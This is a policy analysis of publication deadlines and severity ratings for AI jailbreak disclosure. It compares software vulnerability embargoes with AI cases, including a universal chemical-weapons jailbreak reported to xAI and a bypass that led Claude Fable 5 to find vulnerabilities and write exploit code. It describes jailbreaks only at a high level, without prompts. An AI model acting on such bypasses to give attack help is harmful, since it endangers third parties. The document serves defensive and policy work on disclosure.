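In the exposure model, the repair time is fixed. Arora, Telang and Xu let the vendor choose it in their 2008 model of the best disclosure deadline. Ozment describes their 2004 version. Attackers may rediscover a flaw at a random time, and the longer it stays unfixed, the more likely they are to have done so. A planner such as CERT/CC wants the best outcome for society, while the vendor prefers to write the patch slowly because hurrying costs more.

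In this model, a vendor without a deadline takes longer to patch a flaw than is good for its users. The planner therefore threatens to publish the flaw by a deadline earlier than the vendor would like, mainly to make the vendor work faster. If the vendor misses the deadline, the planner publishes anyway and accepts some attacks, because attackers might find the flaw themselves during a longer delay. Neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is the best policy, even when some users fail to install the patch.

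Ozment criticises Arora and colleagues for not weighing the harm of early publication against the risk that attackers rediscover the flaw. The table of embargo lengths covers part of that comparison. Publishing a prompt after 14 days instead of 90 gives up about 74 days of protection if rediscovery is rare, but only about 10 if it is easy. If it is rare, the threat to publish would have to speed up many other repairs to be worth carrying out.

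Users don't have to install fixes to a hosted AI model, so slow installation is no reason to extend the deadline, but a rushed fix can make the model refuse more harmless requests. The people harmed by a jailbreak are often not the developer's customers, whereas a software vendor usually hears complaints from customers whose machines are attacked. The AI developer may therefore have less commercial reason to hurry, which strengthens the case for outside pressure.

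The planner could also threaten to announce only that a serious jailbreak remains unfixed. This threat is weaker than a threat to publish the prompt, but for a biological jailbreak it is easier to believe.

Arora and colleagues also argued that new products should have longer deadlines because attackers don't know them well yet. Ozment thought that obvious flaws would be found soon after release, which seems closer to what happens with AI models. Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5 within days of its launch, and FAR.AI's program can try the same combinations of old techniques on any new model. A jailbreak of a new model could still need a longer deadline if it depended on a feature that few outsiders had studied.

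Ozment also describes a model by Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan in which the deadline can vary. They found that the best deadline depends on how difficult the patch is, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the product. They also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will release a patch. Similarly, a disclosure policy might not ensure that every company fixes a jailbreak that works on several companies' AI models.

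## Whether developers act without a publication deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu assume in their model that vendors patch too slowly unless someone threatens to publish. Researchers can check this against years of records for software, but there are only a few reports with dates for AI, so much of the argument about AI depends on developers' incentives.

### Project Zero's fix record

By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch. In February 2015, the team began offering a 14-day grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the other 60 unfixed.

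The timing suggests that vendors work towards the publication deadline. On day 90 they still had 298 flaws to fix, and fixed 80% of them in the next 14 days. Monthly patch releases explain part of this burst. But if the patches had already been finished and were only waiting for a monthly release, which could fall on any day, only about half would have come out in those two weeks.

Schoen (2022), writing for the team, broke down the flaws that it reported from 2019 to 2021 and that vendors had since fixed:

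| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Within 90 days | After the grace period | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 5% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 5% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 2% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 4% | 25 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 57% | 109 |
| All vendors | 346 | 84% | 5% | 61 |

These figures leave out 14 flaws that vendors declined to fix and 11 that were still open. The average time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the team's choice of targets may have affected the numbers as much as vendors' behaviour did.

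The larger problem is that every one of these flaws had a deadline, so they can't be compared with flaws that had none. Schoen suspects that vendors act faster on Project Zero's reports than on other people's, both because the team will publish and because its reports are reliable. The two effects can't be separated using the record. The team's best evidence is a comparison with the years before it existed, when vendors chose the date and were often much slower. Project Zero also says that one vendor's response time for the same product improved by 40% over seven years, though vendors may have become faster in those years anyway. It also believes that some vendors handle its reports before those without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying other finders' reports.

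A deadline doesn't guarantee a fix either. In Project Zero's public records for 2026, 46 flaws had reached their 90-day deadline by 3 November. Vendors had fixed 37 of them (80%) in time. Six were still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

In Schoen's figures for open-source browsers, developers took an average of 8.8 days to write a patch and make its code public, then another 37.3 days to release it to users. The developer of a hosted AI model can skip most of that second stage. An AI company therefore has less excuse than a browser maker for taking two months to deliver a fix, such as a classifier, unless the fix itself is hard to make.

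### How publication changed the speed of patches

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang also studied how publication affected real patches, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang. Their 2006 paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. They published a journal version in 2010 as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

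This study is the most direct evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but it concerns publication itself, not the threat of it. CERT/CC already had its 45-day rule in the years the data cover, so many of the flaws that were still private also had a deadline. The study therefore can't show how vendors behave when they expect no publication. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, and thought its contacts and technical analysis might explain this. If so, a coordinator can speed up repairs without threatening to publish, which strengthens the case for a jailbreak clearinghouse.

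The effect of publication on how quickly vendors patch is hard to measure because finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalysed data the team had released for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch published flaws than private ones. The blogger attributed this to finders tending to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixing those first.

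The blogger then fitted a statistical model that allowed for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. He concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer on average. The difference was about 90% for the least severe flaws and 13% for the most severe. In a revised model, the average difference was 63%.

These percentages deserve little weight. The blogger calculated no margins of error and called the first model's quality very poor. He also seems to have read the result backwards. In this type of model (a Cox regression), a positive coefficient means the patch comes sooner, and his average coefficient for private reporting was positive. On that reading, vendors patched privately reported flaws faster, even after he allowed for severity.

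The reanalysis is too rough to overturn the original finding, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on separating the effect of publication from the effect of the kind of flaw published. Other characteristics matter too. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, modelled patch timing using features of the flaw, the patch, the vendor and the software. Together, the software studies reasonably support deadlines, mostly because vendors' behaviour changes so sharply around Project Zero's dates.

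### The AI embargoes of 2023 and 2024

AI researchers early on adopted the software practice of giving a developer a deadline before publishing, for flaws other than jailbreaks. On 11 July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT. They told OpenAI on 30 August, allowed it 90 days and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* in November, when they believed it was safe to do so.

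The team took 50 days to report the flaw, more than half the time it then gave OpenAI to fix it. In early August, before OpenAI had the report, several other people independently found the trick behind the attack, although they didn't realise that the model was repeating its training data. The embargo therefore protected the most important part of the discovery, but not the trick itself.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how to recover some of a commercial model's parameters. Before publishing it in March 2024, the researchers told every service they knew was vulnerable, and several that were not. OpenAI approved the test on its models in advance and helped confirm that it had worked. The researchers then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their programming interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

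Both embargoes ended in publication, and the second clearly led to changes. But neither flaw involved bypassing a safeguard against misuse. Copying part of a model harms the company that built it, so OpenAI and Google had their own reasons to act quickly. Many of the researchers who found the flaws also worked at Google DeepMind, and one author of the 2024 paper worked at OpenAI. An outsider who reports a jailbreak lacks those connections, and the developer lacks the same self-interest in fixing it quickly.

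### Dated reports of AI weaknesses

This table covers three more recent cases that have at least some dates: the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT agent and the boundary-point attack, both described earlier, and Barton-Cooper's report to xAI. A dash means the table has no date or outcome for that step.

| Weakness | Reported | Acknowledged | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data | 30 August 2023 | – | – | November 2023 |
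| Recovery of part of a model | Before March 2024 | OpenAI approved the test in advance | OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before publication | March 2024 |
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | – | Within one business day | 2025 |
| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model | October 2025 | Automated reply only | – | August 2026, without the method |
| Boundary-point jailbreaks | At least six weeks before publication | Two companies replicated the attack | – | 2026, without the full method |

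Only the last two cases got past misuse safeguards. The table is far too small to give a typical repair time, and its cases are not a representative sample. Researchers tend to write about embargoes that led to a paper or about reports that went badly wrong, while a company that quietly blocks a jailbreak may tell nobody.

Still, the quickest repair followed a report from a government tester that OpenAI was already working with. OpenAI has also worked repeatedly with the UK's AI Security Institute on its biology safeguards. These cases are the best evidence for the companies' side because they show a developer acting on reports from testers it works with. They are much weaker evidence of how it treats unsolicited reports.

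### The reports to SpaceXAI and Google

Barton-Cooper had no such relationship with xAI, which sent him only the automated reply. The company may have blocked the method without telling him, missed his message in a busy inbox full of unfounded claims, or struggled to reproduce a result from redacted screenshots. But a finder can't distinguish any of these from neglect, and Barton-Cooper had no agreed date after which he could ask publicly.

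Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. The button for marking an answer as unsafe sends no acknowledgement and gives the user no way to track the report. The form for reporting unlawful content asks the user to explain which law the answer breaks and warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Google can reasonably answer that it designed these tools to collect feedback from millions of people, and that it treats jailbreaks as a long-term research problem. The tools may work well for that purpose, but they are no use for an embargo, because nobody at Google agrees to anything when a user submits a report.

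Better-known testers, such as Gleave's FAR.AI, have different difficulties. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that the companies do listen but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular finding. In their experience, a report often reached the right team only through a personal contact.

A company that disputes a report's severity may be acting in good faith, because it may know that the model's answer is wrong or already public, as Anthropic said of Pliny's examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are also campaigning for a new system, and they describe their bad experiences without saying how many reports went well. Their complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. Without a publication deadline, a company that disagrees about severity can prolong the argument indefinitely while the weakness remains unfixed.

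### What companies promise to finders

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine AI companies offered to people who find flaws, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It found no public bug bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The other five offered the following:

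| Company | What the bounty covered | Stated time to respond or fix | When the finder could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal biology jailbreaks; security flaws | None | Only that the programme exists and that they take part |
| OpenAI | Universal biology jailbreaks | None | Findings under NDA |
| Google DeepMind | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | A "sensible timeframe" | At a time of their choice, after advance notice |
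| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | None | After a reasonable time to investigate |
| xAI | Security flaws, but not model behaviour | Usually about 1 day to assess and 3 weeks to resolve | After the company closes the report |

The two companies that paid for jailbreaks set no time limit and required finders to stay silent. Google let finders choose when to publish, but excluded jailbreaks. None of the nine offered someone who found a jailbreak both a time limit and a right to publish.

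xAI's row also makes its silence towards Barton-Cooper look less like general slowness. The company had a working process for ordinary security flaws and had decided to keep model behaviour out of it. Its figures come from a programme page last updated in spring 2025, so they may not describe its speed at the time of his report.

The index is already partly out of date, since Anthropic's cyber programme and OpenAI's permanent biology programme both came after it. It also contradicts itself on Meta. Its summary praises the company's bounties for covering catastrophic risks, but its detailed table lists them as covering only privacy and security.

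Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the index's risk assessment grades as a sign of how poorly companies handle disclosure, but the table of terms is much better evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Only one of the six indicators behind those grades concerns bug bounties, and most of the others concern how companies test their own models. A company could therefore get a C+ whether its reporting channel was excellent or terrible.

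Testers a company invites before release don't control publication either. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it must approve anything they publish about the pre-release period, although they are free to publish their own later tests of the released model. Google DeepMind has the final say over the summaries it publishes. These testers may get problems fixed quickly, but they can't use a publication date to press for a fix.

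### Why a developer might delay

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of creating a record that could be used in negligence lawsuits explains some of the silence. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they point to SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI testified in support of it in April 2026, then retreated after public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start.

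This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but OpenAI is also one of the two companies that pay for jailbreaks. Fear of lawsuits better explains why a company would refuse to open a reporting channel than why it would fail to answer a report it has already received. Once a finder has sent an email and kept a copy, the record exists whether or not the company answers, and a court might judge an ignored warning more harshly than a slow repair.

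Publicity about a jailbreak embarrasses the developer, which encourages it to fix the weakness before the public hears about it. If the finder can never publish, the developer avoids the embarrassment without fixing anything. A publication date restores the incentive to fix the weakness, provided that the developer expects the public to learn how long the fix took.

Commercial incentives mostly favour delay, because paying customers notice at once when a fix causes extra refusals, while the third parties a jailbreak might harm don't know it exists. A serious incident would hurt the developer far more than annoying some customers would, but it may never happen, and if it does, investigators may not trace it to a particular model.

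Governments can push developers to act faster than any finder can. After the US government suspended access to Fable 5, Anthropic retrained the model's classifier in about two weeks. Few threats from a researcher could do a company as much damage. But officials can act only on weaknesses they know about, and they are unlikely to step in over every narrow jailbreak. When they don't, a finder's deadline may be the only outside pressure on the developer.

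### Announcing only that a report exists

A finder could put some pressure on a developer without revealing a method by announcing only that the developer has received a report and the date it did. Project Zero's trial of such notices, which covers flaws reported since June 2025, gives some evidence of their effects.

Vendors did not obviously fix flaws faster during Project Zero's trial of announcements. In its records for 2025, vendors fixed 24 of 38 flaws (63%) within 90 days, compared with 80% for 2026 and an average of 84.5% for the decade before the trial. The numbers are small and the mix of products changed, so the announcements probably didn't slow vendors down. Every flaw also already had a deadline, so the records can't show what an announcement would achieve without other pressure.

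They show that a company can tolerate being on the list, as Google has with its long-overdue Pixel flaws. An announcement works only if someone reads it and asks questions. That may be more likely for a chemical-weapons jailbreak than for a flaw in a phone component, because journalists, business customers and officials would understand why the jailbreak mattered.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay announces the report's existence, naming the company, the month and the kind of harm but leaving out the prompt. It appeared about ten months after the report, so any pressure it put on xAI to repair the original weakness came very late. If Barton-Cooper had told xAI in October that he would announce the report's existence after 30 days, he would still have kept the method secret and might have received an answer.

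Anyone can claim to have sent a serious report, and an unknown jailbreaker lacks the record that makes people believe Project Zero. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could check that the jailbreak worked and that the developer had received the report, then publish the date. The developer could add a short statement saying that it had fixed the weakness or that it disputed the severity. This would also protect companies from false claims, which they can't easily disprove on their own.

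Researchers could test whether these announcements work by privately reporting several dozen low-harm jailbreaks of similar severity. For a randomly chosen half, they would tell the developer that the report's existence would become public on day 30. They would then compare repair times between the two halves. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the study by Arora and colleagues, in which the finders decided which reports came with a date.

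## Who judges severity and who is told: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Nobody could use Fable 5 while Anthropic was retraining its classifier in June 2026. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model because of a single jailbreak report, and Anthropic had responded by switching it off for everyone. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but the government evidently disagreed, and they had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

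### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and Anthropic says none found a universal jailbreak.

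Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to review and fix existing code.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm calls it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

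Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it inferred was the basis for the directive.

It is also unclear whether Amazon or somebody else gave Amazon's report to the government, and whether Anthropic saw it first. Anthropic says only that the government "became aware" of the report. If Anthropic did see it first, it probably had no more than three days to act before the government stepped in. Amazon had private ways to reach Anthropic, since it was a partner in Project Glasswing and a member of the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't say whether Amazon used them.

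### The return of the two models

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for assessing AI model security.

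Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. This was probably because the government could limit who used Mythos 5, so its safety depended less on classifiers.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary announced the decision. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with its new classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

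### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June it said that the flaws Fable 5 had found were few, simple and already known. It later tested other models on the same material, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic therefore placed the bypass in the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

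These tests show that other models could match the results in Amazon's report, but not what the same method could have produced with Fable 5 on harder code. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it describes no tests of the method on harder targets.

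The exploit code is another weak point in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the search for flaws, and the company first mentioned the code in its account of 30 June. In July it published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, which put exploit development in a high-risk category that it expects to block. By that standard, the exploit code seems to have gone beyond the safety margin. But the code gave an attacker only a trivial advantage, because much weaker models could write it too. People could therefore accept all of Anthropic's test results and still disagree about severity.

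Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It suspects that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases. A universal jailbreak unblocks much more than a narrow one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of DAN, an early ChatGPT jailbreak that users could add to almost any request, whether about cyberattacks, weapons or sexual content.

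Officials could have answered that nobody knew how far the method extended three days after the launch, and that a suspension would be easier to reverse than a serious cyberattack. But the directive didn't contain that argument, or any other that Anthropic could check.

The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic:

| Claim | Who tested or reported it |
|---|---|
| Weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code | Anthropic |
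| The method exposed no ability unique to Mythos | Anthropic |
| The new classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
| The new classifier flags more harmless coding requests | Anthropic, which gives no figure |
| The old and new safeguards are both "extraordinarily strong" | CAISI tested both, and Anthropic reports its opinion |

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. But an opinion about the safeguards as a whole doesn't establish how serious one bypass was. Anthropic also doesn't say that CAISI measured the 99% figure or repeated the tests on weaker models. The admission about harmless requests is easier to believe without outside testing, because it makes the product look worse.

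CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. If on 12 June CAISI's researchers already thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the department suspended a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. Anthropic doesn't say when they formed that opinion.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to give companies and governments common terms for these disputes. It has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

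An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 goes to output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to separate the good answers from the bad.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
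- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn a known technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. SecurityBrief UK describes three steps: a technique may be public already, within reach of standard testing, or dependent on specialist work and confidential reporting.

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but never lower. They might raise it if one output is very dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known weaknesses. This rule stops a developer from playing down a finding after scoring. It gives less protection during scoring, because a zero for capability gain ends the process and makes the finding CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

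In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same jailbreak is rated severe in December 2021 but CJS-0 today, because ordinary tools can now find the flaw. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

A severity rating therefore needs a date. It can also fall without any repair, because other models keep improving. A developer might leave a serious jailbreak unfixed for a year and see its rating drop to informational.

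If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero for capability gain, and the report that led to Fable 5 being offline for 19 days would have been rated CJS-0. Anthropic published the draft within weeks of the dispute, and it gives decisive weight to the argument Anthropic made during the dispute. That argument is sound but incomplete, since attackers gain little from help they can get elsewhere. But Anthropic's interest in the result is a good reason for somebody else to run the tests.

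### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar". The Forum's version scores four components from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools or models | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
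| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person must steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework combines all four into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. For example, a jailbreak may get a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. Attackers can already buy that service, so the capability gain is zero unless the model does it better than the sellers.

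A zero means companies should deal with a jailbreak through their usual policies and security ratings. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make the jailbreak harmless. It also advises against relying on version 1.0 yet, and Kumari reports that testing against different jailbreaks is still to come.

Microsoft, one of the Forum's founders, says companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone. That makes sense after an attack, but an embargo has to begin before anyone knows the consequences, so its terms have to depend on a forecast like the Forum's.

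Neither scale covers biological or chemical jailbreaks, which could do the most harm, so Barton-Cooper's chemical-weapons finding would have no rating on either. Anthropic judges submissions to its biology bounty by an internal rubric.

### Scoring a hypothetical jailbreak

Suppose a researcher spends three weeks and several thousand dollars finding a jailbreak of a well-protected model. The jailbreak gets the model to search unfamiliar software for flaws and, separately, to write malware. The results are better than existing tools can produce but worse than those of an unprotected model. A skilled prompter still has to correct the model along the way.

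On the Forum's components, the finding might score as follows:

| Component | Kept secret | General description published | Prompt published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The scores of 1 and 2 are judgement calls, and another assessor might score them a point higher or lower. The final rating would also depend on the framework's cut-offs and on the limits that capability gain sets. Publishing the prompt raises the total by half with no change to the model, while publishing a general description adds only one point.

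Anthropic's scale has the same property but gives more credit for secrecy, because a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter has kept it secret. Yet a technique also gets the top score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. An easy jailbreak that a trusted reporter has kept secret therefore qualifies for both scores under the draft. The top score would be more realistic, because one person's silence does little to stop others from finding it. On the Forum's scale, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a technique scores zero only if it is expensive or difficult to find.

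Rewarding secrecy can also delay repairs. If a developer fixes the highest-rated jailbreaks first, one whose finder stays quiet goes further down the list. It may still be unfixed when the embargo ends and publication makes its rating jump. The developer could avoid this by scoring each jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the prompt were public, and scheduling the repair by the higher score. In the example, its engineers would treat the finding as a 9 from the first day.

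Software companies already separate some of these judgements. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three existing systems. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how quickly to act. A single score for jailbreaks would have to cover all three.

### Severity and the length of an embargo

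From January 2027, Anthropic will give other companies less time to fix serious software flaws than to fix less serious ones. If the same rule applied to jailbreaks, developers would have the least time to fix those that could do the most damage each day they went unfixed.

But the details of the most severe jailbreaks are also the most dangerous to publish. If a short deadline ended with the release of a working prompt for extracting dangerous biological information, the finder would be threatening the public to hurry the developer. A short deadline is easier to defend if the finder will publish only a general description or the fact that a weakness remains open. Severity can therefore be a reason both to shorten the embargo and to publish less when it ends.

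A deadline that depends on severity gives the parties another reason to argue about severity. Under such a rule, officials who saw Amazon's finding as a threat to national security might have allowed Anthropic a few days, and Anthropic could have replied that a CJS-0 finding needed no embargo. Project Zero largely avoids this argument because severity doesn't affect its deadlines, although flaws already under attack get only seven days.

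Severity ratings are more useful at the two ends of the scale. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what ordinary tools offer, an embargo protects very little. At the other end, Anthropic plans immediate temporary protections for cases such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate a power grid or the banking system, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the many jailbreaks in between, repair time and the chance of rediscovery are better guides to how long the finder should wait.

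The suspension worked like an unusually effective embargo. Anthropic published a one-sentence description of the bypass on the evening of 12 June, before it had a fix, but nobody could try the method on Fable 5 because the model was offline. However, the suspension also meant that hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model.

### Settling a disagreement

Everyone who might have judged the severity of the Fable 5 bypass had some stake in the result. Anthropic wanted its product back, and finders generally want their discoveries to look important. The government had the power to act on its own judgement but had published no standard for when a jailbreak justified a recall. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It says the directive didn't meet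 those conditions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed appeal to an independent expert would suit a case like this, because an outsider can test the main point in dispute. An evaluator would need the prompts from Amazon's report and access to the models Anthropic named. It could check within days whether those models produce the same results, then try the bypass on harder code to see how much more Fable 5 would reveal. CAISI has the skills, but it belongs to the department that imposed the controls. A government could instead ask an evaluator that has no power to suspend a model and no product to sell.

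The parties also need a rule for the period before the evaluator answers. The developer could act on the higher of the two ratings as long as the steps caused little disruption and were easy to reverse, such as a broad temporary block on similar requests. If the evaluator later chose the lower rating, users would have faced some unnecessary refusals for a few days. Suspending a whole model disrupts users far more, so it should normally wait for the evaluator's answer, unless attacks have begun. The publication deadline should keep running during this period so that a developer can't gain time by disputing the rating.

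### Telling governments

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised the US government that it would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards so that the government could test them. It also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with advance copies of its reports on misuse.

These promises set no deadline in hours or days, and they don't define a "significant" jailbreak. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by comparison, sets a 24-hour limit for early warnings about exploited flaws. A severity scale could supply a threshold for notice, for instance a rating of CJS-3 or above. Anthropic would still score findings first, so officials might never hear about one it underrated.

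The promises also cover only one government, though an attacker could use an unfixed jailbreak against a hospital in any country. Fable 5 has users around the world, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test its safeguards before release, but Anthropic made no similar public commitment to the UK when it restored the model.

Early notice lets officials warn likely victims and check the repair. It also lets them suspend the model before the developer has finished investigating, as happened with Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum worries that companies will share less if they expect penalties, and that case makes the worry more plausible. A company that finds a weakness in a rival's model may also hesitate to write it down if the report could take the rival's product off the market. Officials could reduce these fears by stating in advance which findings might lead to a suspension and by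 putting their evidence in writing.

Anthropic has also agreed to take part in what it describes as an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, set up under section 2(d) of the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. That description fits Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. Anthropic lists its promise to notify officials about jailbreaks separately, which suggests that reports of jailbreaks will reach the government by another route.

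Under that division, a report like Amazon's would have to go to two places. The software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified would go to the order's clearinghouse, which could alert the maintainers of the affected code. The prompt that got past the safeguards would go to Anthropic and its government contacts. According to Anthropic, the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were already known, so the clearinghouse would have had little to do. The dispute was about the prompt, and the clearinghouse doesn't appear to cover prompts.
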